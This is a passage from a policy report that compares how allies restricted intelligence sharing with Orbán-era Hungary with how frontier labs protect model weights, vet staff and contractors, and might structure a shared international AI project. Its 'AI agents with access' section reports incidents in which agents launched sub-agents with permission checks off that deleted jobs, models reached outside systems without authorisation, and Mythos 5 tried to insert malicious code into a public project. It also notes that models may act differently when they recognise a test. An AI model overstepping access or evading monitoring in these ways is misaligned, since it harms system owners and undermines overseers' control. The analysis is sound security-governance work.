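The European Commission asked Hungary for an explanation but did not treat the accusations as proven. Individual governments went further. Tusk said he spoke in EU meetings only when he had to, and then as little as possible. After the first recordings came out, the Czech president, Petr Pavel, called for his country to reconsider what information it shared with Budapest. United24 Media's *EU Restricts Classified Intel to Hungary Amid Signs of Leaks to Russia* and the VSquare journalists cite a Politico report that the EU was limiting the confidential material it sent to Hungary and that leaders were meeting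 in smaller groups. No EU body announced such a restriction, and diplomats told The Kyiv Independent that formal meetings still had to include all 27 members.

On 12 April Hungarian voters removed Orbán's government. The opposition leader, Péter Magyar, won a majority large enough to change the constitution (Gizińska, *Magyar's first 100 days in office*). Szijjártó stayed away from the next meeting of EU foreign ministers. He now also faced accusations of destroying sensitive documents (Zsiros 2026, *Where is Szijjártó?*).

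During the campaign Magyar had accused Szijjártó of treason, which carries a life sentence in Hungary, and had promised an investigation. Hungarian legal experts thought the offence of spying on the EU's main institutions for a country outside the EU might fit better. Hungary had created that offence after the case of Béla Kovács, a member of the European Parliament accused of spying for Russia. A prosecutor would still have to show that a foreign minister talking to his counterpart was spying, and Szijjártó could argue that deciding what to tell other governments was part of his job.

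On 16 July Magyar said at a press conference that, to his knowledge, an investigation had begun. Bandouil, in *Hungary opens investigation into former FM Szijjarto's Russia ties*, reports this as the launch of an official inquiry, but Windisch (2026), in *Magyar Péter a Szijjártó-vizsgálatról*, gives Magyar's more cautious wording. Magyar did not name the investigating body. He said that the material included secret documents and foreign ministry papers, and that he did not want to prejudge the outcome.

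That same week Szijjártó gave up his seat in parliament to become global director of external affairs at the Chinese carmaker BYD, according to Europa Press' *Hungría investiga los lazos de su exministro de Exteriores Péter Szijjarto* (2026). This led to two further inquiries. The government began examining BYD's investment in Hungary, according to ABC News' *Hungary probes deal with China's BYD carmaker after ex-foreign minister takes job* (2026). On 16 September parliament's national security committee voted to examine whether his new job was a security risk, and wants to question him in person, according to Somogyi (2026), in *Vizsgálatot indít a nemzetbiztonsági bizottság Szijjártó Péter BYD-s munkája miatt*. Neither is about the calls to Lavrov. No charges or findings from the Russia investigation appear to be public.

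### How allies tell one member less

Originator control does little to stop a paper from circulating among NATO's own members, so a state that distrusts Hungary has to act before it contributes one. It can leave out the sensitive parts or keep the paper out of NATO's system altogether. The NATO official quoted by Odessa Journal said that allies were putting less classified intelligence into the central channels because Hungary was among the recipients, so every other member received less too.

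Allies can send the full version through bilateral channels instead, as the 1997 agreement allows. A group of allies can also meet without the distrusted government before the formal session, as Lithuania tried to arrange in 2023. Such a meeting works well for comparing intelligence or agreeing on a common position. But only the full membership can take the decision, so the distrusted government eventually learns what is proposed, though perhaps too late for a warning to be much use.

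Oral briefings leave no document to copy or forward, which makes them a good precaution against someone like Simm, who photographed papers. They do little to stop a minister who repeats conversations over the telephone, and they make a leak harder to trace.

Classifying a document at a higher level reduces the number of people who can read it and adds records of who has seen it. This cannot by itself keep the document from a member state, since every member has people cleared to the top level.

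The need-to-know rule is more promising because it gives a reason for refusal that applies to everyone. In the June 2025 call, Szijjártó complained to Sorokin that the EU would not show him its documents on 2Rivers, a Dubai company trading in Russian oil, because it could see no clear Hungarian interest in the case, as Cieśla and colleagues report. NATO could give a similar reason because Hungary had opted out of its mission to coordinate military aid and training for Ukraine in 2024. A NATO diplomat acknowledged that allies did not discuss certain operational plans for Ukraine in front of Hungarian officials, mainly because Hungary took no part in the work, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). Allies would probably have wanted to keep those plans from Hungary anyway, but they could do so without accusing it of anything.

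Landsbergis claimed that Putin had a mole in "all European and NATO official meetings". Such a mole could not have given Russia every NATO document, because under the need-to-know rule, membership alone does not entitle a government to every paper. But the claim is right about formal decisions. NATO works by consensus, so each government must know what it is agreeing to, and a minister with a seat in the Council has a need-to-know for anything the Council decides.

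### Portugal, Austria and Montenegro

In April 1974 army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, and Communists entered the provisional government the following month. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, in which ministers discuss the alliance's nuclear weapons, was due to meet in Rome that November, but the allies called the meeting off rather than hold it with Portugal present. Portugal then stayed out of the group's work, apparently by agreement, and received fewer sensitive papers.

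The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, thought Portugal might be lost to communism and considered pushing it out of the alliance. His ambassador in Lisbon, Frank Carlucci, argued for supporting the moderates. Carlucci's view prevailed and proved right. The Socialists won the election of April 1975, moderate officers defeated a left-wing revolt that November, and an elected government took office in 1976. Portugal remained an ally throughout and later returned to nuclear planning. The restriction did little harm partly because nuclear planning already had its own group and rules, so the allies could exclude Portugal from it while continuing to cooperate in other areas.

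In Austria, foreign services distrusted one agency, the domestic intelligence service (BVT). Police raided it in February 2018 and seized large amounts of data. The interior minister at the time belonged to the Freedom Party, which had a cooperation agreement with Putin's party, United Russia. A court later found most of the searches unlawful. Foreign services feared that the seized files included their material, and some cut back what they sent. Finland's service sent a query about a suspected Russian spy to all its European partners except the Austrians.

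Those partners met in the Berne Club, an informal group of European security services outside the EU's structures, so no treaty gave Austria a right to its seat. The club also sent a team to inspect the BVT, a step that NATO and the EU apparently never took with Hungary. The team found serious weaknesses in the agency's security, and its report leaked in 2019. Austria replaced the BVT with a new agency in December 2021. In 2024 police arrested a former BVT officer on suspicion of spying for Russia, so the doubts were probably not only about one minister.

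Montenegro's case is the least clear. It joined NATO in 2017 under a party that had governed for almost three decades. In 2020 that party lost power to a coalition that included pro-Russian politicians who had opposed membership. The new government promised to honour its obligations to the alliance. Within months, the ousted party, which wanted to regain control of the intelligence agency, accused the agency's new chief of exposing foreign intelligence officers. Local media reported that allies were sharing less intelligence with Montenegro. NATO did not confirm any restriction, and outsiders could not tell whether the reports were true.

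### The costs of informal exclusion

The benefit of excluding a member depends on why it leaks. In the earlier example of twelve allies with a shared war plan, excluding the careless one reduces the yearly chance of a leak from about 28 percent to 10. Bringing it up to the others' standard reduces the chance to 11 percent and keeps all twelve informed. But if a government passes on secrets as a matter of policy, its chance of leaking is close to 100 percent, and only excluding it can protect the plan, however careful the other eleven are.

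Withholding information from a distrusted government protects secrets but leads to worse decisions. When Tusk says little in a meeting, even the governments Poland trusts hear less from it. British planners faced the same trade-off over NATO's intelligence papers in 1950. An excluded member also keeps its vote, so a government that has missed the preparatory talks may refuse to agree at the formal meeting, or agree without understanding what it has accepted.

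Exclusion also lacks due process. If Hungary did not know that the separate channels existed, it could not dispute the reasons for them. No one had to set out the evidence, hear a reply or set a date to review the decision. The restriction also affected Hungarian officials who may have done nothing wrong, such as the counter-intelligence officers who wanted to expel Sushkov.

Allies can easily confuse disagreement with grounds for distrust. Hungary angered its partners by vetoing sanctions and aid to Ukraine, but Kinga Redłowska, a sanctions expert at the London think tank RUSI, told Cieśla and colleagues that a state can legitimately withhold its consent in a system based on unanimity. If allies started to treat obstructive votes as evidence of disloyalty, they could withhold classified information to punish dissent. NATO officials seem to have distinguished between the two fairly well.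 One of them told Euractiv that Hungary had always behaved far more responsibly in NATO than in the EU.

It is not publicly known who intercepted and recorded a foreign minister's calls over about two years. The transcripts came out in the last two weeks of an election campaign. The timing and the unknown source do not make them false, but if unnamed officials can declare a government untrustworthy shortly before its voters go to the polls, they could do the same to a more honest government too.

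Even so, the informal method has advantages over a formal one. Allies can start it within a day, limit it to one subject and end it without a vote. A formal procedure would probably need the consent of every other member, as Article 7 does, and at least one of them will usually side with the suspected government. Some of the informal method's faults could be corrected without changing a treaty. For example, the allies could tell a government privately that they are restricting what it receives, give the reasons as far as their sources allow, and agree to review the decision after six months.

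### How a government regains access

No one formally suspended Hungary, so there is no formal way to reinstate it. Each ally that was withholding information decides for itself when to resume sharing it, and outsiders may never learn that it has.

Magyar's government has tried to regain allies' trust. In May 2026 he promised that Hungary would again be "a reliable partner", according to Daily News Hungary. NATO (2026) reports that Secretary General Mark Rutte received him in Brussels on 28 May and praised Hungary's peacekeepers in Kosovo and the multinational headquarters it hosts. Both contributions date from Orbán's time, so the praise does not show whether allies had resumed sending intelligence. According to the defence ministry's website, defence.hu, a NATO representative, Colomina, has since told Hungarian officials that the alliance recognises the shift in their government's policy.

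By mid-June the government had dismissed the heads of all Hungary's intelligence agencies. Panyi (2026), in *Magyar Purges Orbán-Era Spy Chiefs, Names Russia Hybrid Warfare Expert*, reports that one aim was to rebuild trust among allies. Péter Buda, a former counter-intelligence officer who had publicly criticised Orbán's policy on Russia, took over strategic oversight of the services. Buda said he would stay only as long as the reform remained professional and free of party politics, but his superior is Magyar's former campaign manager.

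Dismissing every chief is a quick signal that allies can see, like the purges of communist officers in the 1990s, but it has the same drawback. The allies' main complaint was about ministers, and at least one of the services had apparently resisted them. Good replacements are also hard to find. Sources in Panyi (2026), published in *Goulash*, describe the interim head of military intelligence as a poor choice. They also allege that, after critical articles about him, the agency was ordered to use its surveillance powers on nearly 20 current and former officers it suspected of talking to journalists. Neither the agency nor the defence ministry replied to questions. If the allegation is true, allies may wonder how much has changed.

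Portugal and Austria both regained trust over several years, through changes that other countries could observe. Portugal held an election and defeated a revolt, while Austria underwent an outside inspection and created a new agency. Hungary has had an election and has a new prime minister. It could also ask the NATO Office of Security for an inspection and the EU for an assessment visit, which would give allies firmer evidence than their impression of the new prime minister. However, these checks would test registries, vetting and computers, whereas the suspicion was about what a minister said on the telephone.

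Allies will want to know which of their confidential remarks reached Moscow. The investigation Magyar announced in July matters because the best evidence is probably in the Hungarian foreign ministry's files, if nobody has destroyed them.

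## How are frontier model weights protected today, and who is vetted?

Allies that distrust a government can send it fewer classified documents. This limits the damage because each member receives secrets over time, and one leak exposes only some of them. A company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, keeps much of its value in a single set of files, the model weights. It has little left to withhold from anyone who has copied them.

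### Why weights are worth stealing

Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. A thief with enough computers can run the copy and retrain it to remove safeguards such as its refusal to help with biological weapons. The developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model, but not someone running a stolen copy.

The owner also cannot get the copy back. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither was a frontier model, but both companies lost control of their weights through someone they had trusted with a copy.

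In other ways, weights are easier to protect than a document. Anyone who reads a war plan knows what it says, but millions of people can use a model over the internet without receiving its weights. OpenAI says it gives outsiders access this way so that the weights and source code "remain controlled", according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Most of a company's staff can also work through tools that never show them the files, so few people have a need-to-know for the weights.

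The size of model weights also makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could send that out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the company limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months. The text of the roughly 3,000 pages that Herman Simm gave to Russia would get through the same limit in a minute or two. A traffic limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so physical security and staff vetting still matter.

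### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of protecting weights uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. Its five security levels grade a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop, whereas NATO's four levels grade a document by the harm its disclosure would do.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough scale of one operation |
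|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

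Insiders first appear at level 3, alongside criminal gangs. An insider recruited by a foreign intelligence service belongs at a higher level because he has a state's resources behind him. The report describes 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm of one co-author. The report's advice on personnel is mostly to give fewer people access to the weights and to run an insider-threat programme.

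Later work has extended the scale without replacing it. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It concentrates on what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and the organisation's own abilities. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, are working towards such a standard, which is to cover insiders as well as computers, buildings and suppliers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort in the United States to reach that level.

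RAND has also adapted the scale to the techniques and know-how behind a model, and its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them. Unlike weights, this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation. Péter Szijjártó's calls to Moscow posed the same problem for the EU, because no registry or traffic limit stops a person from talking. Technical controls can do much to protect weights, but a company depends more on choosing trustworthy people to protect its ideas.

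### What the laboratories promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July edition of a voluntary framework, recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or once they can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. But Anthropic does not commit to level 4 if its competitors stay below it. It argues that if careful companies paused to improve their security while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

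At the second threshold, the policy also recommends that even malicious insiders with the most access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably mean restricting everyone, including the chief executive. This is stricter than NATO's principle, which lets states exempt their ministers from vetting.

Anthropic has unilaterally promised to maintain or improve its current protections, known as ASL-3. It activated them in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). That same month, it narrowed the range of attackers they had to withstand. The policy had previously expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, including anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights,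 and therefore the employees best placed to steal them.

The change was arguably honest, since a company gains nothing by promising a defence it does not have. But it also lowered the standard just as Anthropic needed to meet it.

The 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties RAND's security levels to what a model can do. It recommends level 2 for models that give serious help with a biological attack and level 4 for those that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 instead describes specific controls, such as giving staff the least access they need and commissioning outside audits. It requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability.

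### What they do in practice

Anthropic has disclosed the most about its practice, mainly in a 186-page report on its models' risks published in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, lists ten controls on the weights, including two-party approval for access, limits on outgoing traffic, hardware security keys and a fresh login every hour for the most privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten and did not identify which six. The company also acknowledges in its report that neither it nor any other frontier developer can stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack.

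Outside estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company falls short of its own promise. Anthropic had undertaken to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, and the critic points out that these would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Google and Amazon also run data centres that Anthropic uses. However, Anthropic promised only to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", so some attackers could succeed without Anthropic breaking its promise.

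Anthropic has delayed some of its security goals. It moved the deadline for a trial of extreme security practices from May to September 2026 so that its staff could work on more basic improvements. Anthropic reports in its list of safety goals that by October it had built a prototype of a research environment cut off from outside networks, but had given less attention to the physical security such a site would need. Its deadline for completing a strong majority of the basic improvements is July 2027.

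Less is publicly known about practice at the other two. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had confined sensitive projects to selected staff, added fingerprint checks at some doors and blocked outgoing internet connections by default. A year earlier, the newspaper had reported that both OpenAI and Google were vetting staff and recruits more thoroughly because of concern about Chinese espionage. Neither report shows how many people can reach the weights or how many applicants failed the checks.

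### Clearances, employees and contractors

In October 2024 Anthropic published the personnel controls it planned. Employees would have one of several clearance levels, with permissions that depended on their role. Nobody would have standing access to the weights. Someone who needed them would give a justification, get a colleague's approval and then receive temporary access with only the permissions they needed. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to encourage staff to report risks. The list does not mention background checks.

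Anthropic promises in its policy to show its risk reports to "regular-clearance staff", meaning staff cleared by the company rather than by a state. American companies can get government clearances for employees only if the government sponsors them for classified work. OpenAI, for example, announced in January 2025 that researchers with security clearances would review how US national laboratories used its models. Government clearances protect the government's secrets, and the government doesn't grant one just because an engineer can copy a company's weights.

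A two-person rule probably protects weights better than a clearance would. Suppose 1 in 1,000 employees would steal the weights given the chance. If any one of 200 people can copy the files alone, the chance that at least one of them is a thief is about 18 percent. If the company cuts access to 20 people, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If copying also requires two people, a thief must deceive a colleague, unless the two collude. The rule's weakness is that approval becomes a habit, and people rarely refuse a request from someone they work with every day.

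Anthropic's vetting was weakest among contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated or tested its models for outside vendors could use them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that only the vendors had vetted these people. In NATO, by contrast, members know which government vetted a colleague. Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about, and that such a person could probably have got hired. Its review of the chats found no clearly concerning misuse. The contractors had no access to weights, but the case shows that far more people than a company's own staff can have some kind of privileged access.

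### What may an employer investigate?

A state vetting an official can search police and intelligence records and ask allies to do the same. A private employer has few of these powers, and the law limits how it can use the ones it has.

In the United States, an employer needs an applicant's written permission to buy a background report, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. Federal law bars most private employers from using a polygraph. Several states, including California, restrict when an employer may ask about convictions. These laws protect people from losing work over old or false records, but a company that follows them will learn about debts and crimes more easily than about contact with a foreign intelligence service.

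American law also bars a company from rejecting people for their national origin, and generally from turning away refugees or permanent residents because they are not citizens. There are exceptions where a law, a government contract or a federal security programme requires it. But export rules give companies a reason to restrict foreign nationals' access, because showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country.

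Excluding foreigners would also deprive AI companies of many top researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that in 2022 about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. NATO's directive does not treat a second nationality as in itself a reason to refuse clearance, and an AI company has even more to lose than NATO from a blanket ban.

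In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them adequately. A more detailed code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights. This is the closest thing to a vetting rule for AI companies in the three jurisdictions. However, EU data protection law allows private employers to process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it, so the checks can differ between member states.

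Britain vets people for national security only if the government or an approved contractor sponsors their post, and it does not require most applicants to disclose old, minor convictions. Its National Security Act 2023 sets a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison for taking trade secrets for a foreign power.

The United States has done more to regulate the models than to vet the people who work on them. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats a later export control directive as a sign of how tightly Washington can control AI companies. It also finds that the companies still decide ad hoc who may use their frontier models.

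California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. Its law counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A policy framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would count the theft itself. That rule is better because a warning is of little use once a stolen model has injured someone.

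### The Google engineer and other cases

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to his personal cloud account. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He pitched investors an AI supercomputer based on an adapted copy of Google's. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google.

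The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the secrets Ding stole as designs for Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He did not take model weights. The stolen secrets could help a competitor train its own models, but only after it had spent years and a great deal of money.

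In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge wrote that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

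On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives his fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

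A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because Ding started stealing three years later. Most of the warning signs came from his conduct at work, as with the American spies who had held clearances for years before they began spying. For about a year, he sent hundreds of confidential files to a personal account on his own employer's cloud service. A more careful thief might have done much better. Ding's sentence is also a weak deterrent compared with the twelve and a half years Herman Simm got.

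The other case from 2026 involved contractors at vendors that label data for Anthropic. A few of them exploited a flaw to get a digital key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. They could reach that model for about two weeks. Nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic learned of the access in April from an outside tip, much as an outsider had raised the alarm about Simm, and closed the route the same day.

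No employee is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is weaker evidence of good security than it seems, because copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so a theft could go unnoticed. A state that stole them would also have good reason to keep the theft secret and use them.

### AI agents with access

Personnel vetting also does not cover AI agents, a growing group of insiders. These are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and laboratories give them access to internal systems so that they can write code and run experiments. At Anthropic, Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's production systems. For one 24-minute review, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to more internal messages, documents and code than most new employees would see in their first month.

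An AI agent has no debts, relatives or former employers for investigators to check. A developer can test it thousands of times before giving it access, which no vetting authority can do with a person. But the tests may not resemble the job, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Requiring two copies to approve a request is therefore probably a weaker safeguard than requiring two employees, who may have different loyalties.

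Anthropic's August report describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company noticed only because of the damage. It believes that agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because nobody had been logging its activity. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident. Its automated monitors cover everything some of its agents write, but as little as 0.02 percent of other internal traffic.

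Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems outside the laboratories during security tests. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards, and an error in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet.

By January 2027 Anthropic wants to have full records of its critical development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". This is a sensible form of aftercare, because no security team could read that much. But it also means a model would help run the system meant to catch it, as Simm did in Estonia. Anthropic could reduce that risk by having people, or a model from a different developer, check a sample of the records that the monitoring model marks as harmless.

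The strongest models may also help outsiders who have no access. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. According to the blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, in ten of the runs a model acted against real targets on the internet without being told to. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. That falls well short of stealing weights, but it makes RAND's 2024 assumption that serious attacks take teams of people and months of work less safe. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and removed its usual safeguards, and a thief with the weights could do the same.

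## What would comparable entry conditions for a shared AI project contain?

A shared AI project would be a frontier AI laboratory or programme that several states ran together. Its members might distrust one another as much as NATO's do, and a thief would need to succeed only once. Even so, security is one argument for involving governments. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, nobody may be able to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

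Researchers have proposed many such projects, often under the label "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that the Simon Institute counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label, some of them only for testing models. Many leave open who could join. Brundage says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that his definition does not settle how many countries would be members or which ones.

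### What the published proposals require

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one of the strictest versions. A single facility, cut off from the internet and perhaps in Singapore, would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for disclosing secrets and could not join similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that admitting more countries may weaken security, so they would let many countries join the ban on outside development but only a few take part in the most advanced research. *Taking control* (2023) restates the plan and includes security clearances and regular vulnerability tests.

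Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. But Klaus Fuchs, who passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, had joined it with a British team, and the Americans had accepted Britain's word that he was reliable.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution whose founders would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members could use models over the cloud and join less sensitive research. The institution could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it for serious breaches, such as passing technology on without permission. NATO's and the EU's rules on classified information contain no similar penalties. But the proposal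 would introduce widespread security clearances only once AI capabilities crossed thresholds that the members had agreed in advance.

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the most specific plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. He models the project on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and half the computing power. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

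If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, six would have to agree, and any four could block it. MacAskill calls the plan work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong. He proposes "very strong" information security but does not set out how to vet staff.

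None of these proposals applies NATO's conditions one by one to model weights, so the comparison below is inference except where it cites a proposal.

### Authorities and clearances

Each member of a shared AI project would need a security authority, as in NATO, so that the other members know who is responsible. This authority would need different powers, because NATO's classified documents are mostly in government offices, whereas model weights are in data centres that companies often own. It would need a legal right to enter those data centres, read their access records and stop work there.

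To avoid another case like Herman Simm's, the project could bar anyone who grants clearances from accessing the weights, and ask another member's service to help vet the head of each authority. It would also need a central security office with the power to give orders, which the NATO Office of Security lacks. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a director of security and a board of independent experts to audit how the institution applies its security rules.

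NATO's criteria for clearing people would mostly suit an AI project, because debts and blackmail can affect an engineer as much as a diplomat. But if members accepted one another's clearances without review, as in NATO, a spy would need to get past only the most lenient authority. For the few people with access to the model weights, a joint panel could instead review the home state's findings and decide whether to grant clearance. Intelligence services would resist handing over files that reveal their sources, so the panel might have to work from summaries.

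A NATO SECRET clearance can last ten years, which is far too long to leave someone's use of model weights unchecked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a team that continuously monitors who has access to each part of the model infrastructure and how they use it, looking for unusual behaviour and access it can remove. A shared project could require this monitoring in addition to clearance and make managers justify each person's access every few months.

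### An agreement before any access

NATO's agreement on protecting classified information, the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, took effect for Finland months after the country joined the alliance. Some earlier members had a longer gap. Based on dates in the Dutch government's treaty database, the gap was 283 days for Estonia and 428 for Albania.

Such a gap would be too risky for a shared AI project, since a thief can copy model weights in hours. The project could avoid it by making the security agreement part of its founding treaty and withholding access until the treaty and the necessary national laws were in force.

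The agreement would also have to cover what happens when a member leaves. NATO members remain bound to protect the information they have received after they leave, but a similar promise would offer weak protection if a departing state had its own copy of the weights. The state could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. An exit clause is reliable only if the member never controlled the system and its access can be ended when it leaves.

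One sympathetic government should not be able to block a member's suspension. The suspected member should have no vote on its own case, and a large majority of the others should be enough to suspend it. The agreement could also let the security office suspend access for a few weeks while members examine the evidence. A suspension clause like this would have given Hungary's allies an alternative to excluding it informally, and given Hungary a chance to reply.

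### Assessment and inspection

After surveying a partner's security, NATO can begin by sending less sensitive documents and send more as trust grows. Model weights cannot be shared gradually, because the first copy gives away the whole model. A shared project could instead begin with access to the model over a network, then allow supervised work on an older model, and let people work with the newest weights only at the end.

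Much useful work needs only the first or second stage. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a joint project on AI safety, warns that participants might copy the weights or clone a model through its outputs, and suggests limiting membership. It also notes that researchers can design tests and look for dangerous behaviour over a network connection. Those who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but may not need the latest ones.

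Assessors could also test a site more directly than NATO can test a registry. They could put a worthless file the size of the real weights on the site's machines and hire a skilled team to steal it. A successful theft would prove that the site was not ready, but a failed one would be weaker evidence that it was secure, because a state might spend years on a real attempt.

NATO's rules on atomic information are a better model for later inspections than its general policy, because they set a timetable. The 1964 *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation* requires inspections at least every twelve months. Inspectors must report within 30 days, and the inspected body then has another 30 days to say how it has corrected each fault. The Secretary General takes any remaining dispute to the North Atlantic Council. A shared project could copy this timetable and add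 automatic suspension for serious faults that a member fails to correct, so that the member's friends could not keep postponing the penalty.

NATO members must also physically count their American atomic documents every year and report any that are missing. Counting would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model's weights, so inspectors would have to check records of every access and every large data transfer. The people under inspection must not be able to alter those records.

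*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping model weights at a few sites, with safeguards against insiders whose effectiveness another party can verify. It warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes special hardware that would guard the weights and could help states prove they are keeping their commitments. Members would still have to trust whoever designed and made the hardware.

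### Control over copies and the most sensitive models

Originator control is harder to apply to model weights than to a document. A NATO paper usually has one author, but several states could supply the money, chips, data and researchers for an AI model's development. The founding treaty would have to name an owner, presumably the project itself, and specify who must approve each copy.

The same rule should cover models derived from the original. A member could train its own model on the shared model's answers and reproduce some of the shared model's abilities without access to the weights. NATO says its directive on handling information lets an originator add a marking that limits a document's distribution. A marking cannot stop a member from training on the shared model's answers, but limits on the number and type of requests can make this slower and easier to detect.

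MacAskill's plan would enforce originator control with encryption instead of relying on a promise. Encryption would protect stored weights from a host that tried to seize them. But the project must decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls the machines might copy them while it runs. The plan would therefore need secure hardware, or inspectors from several states at the site.

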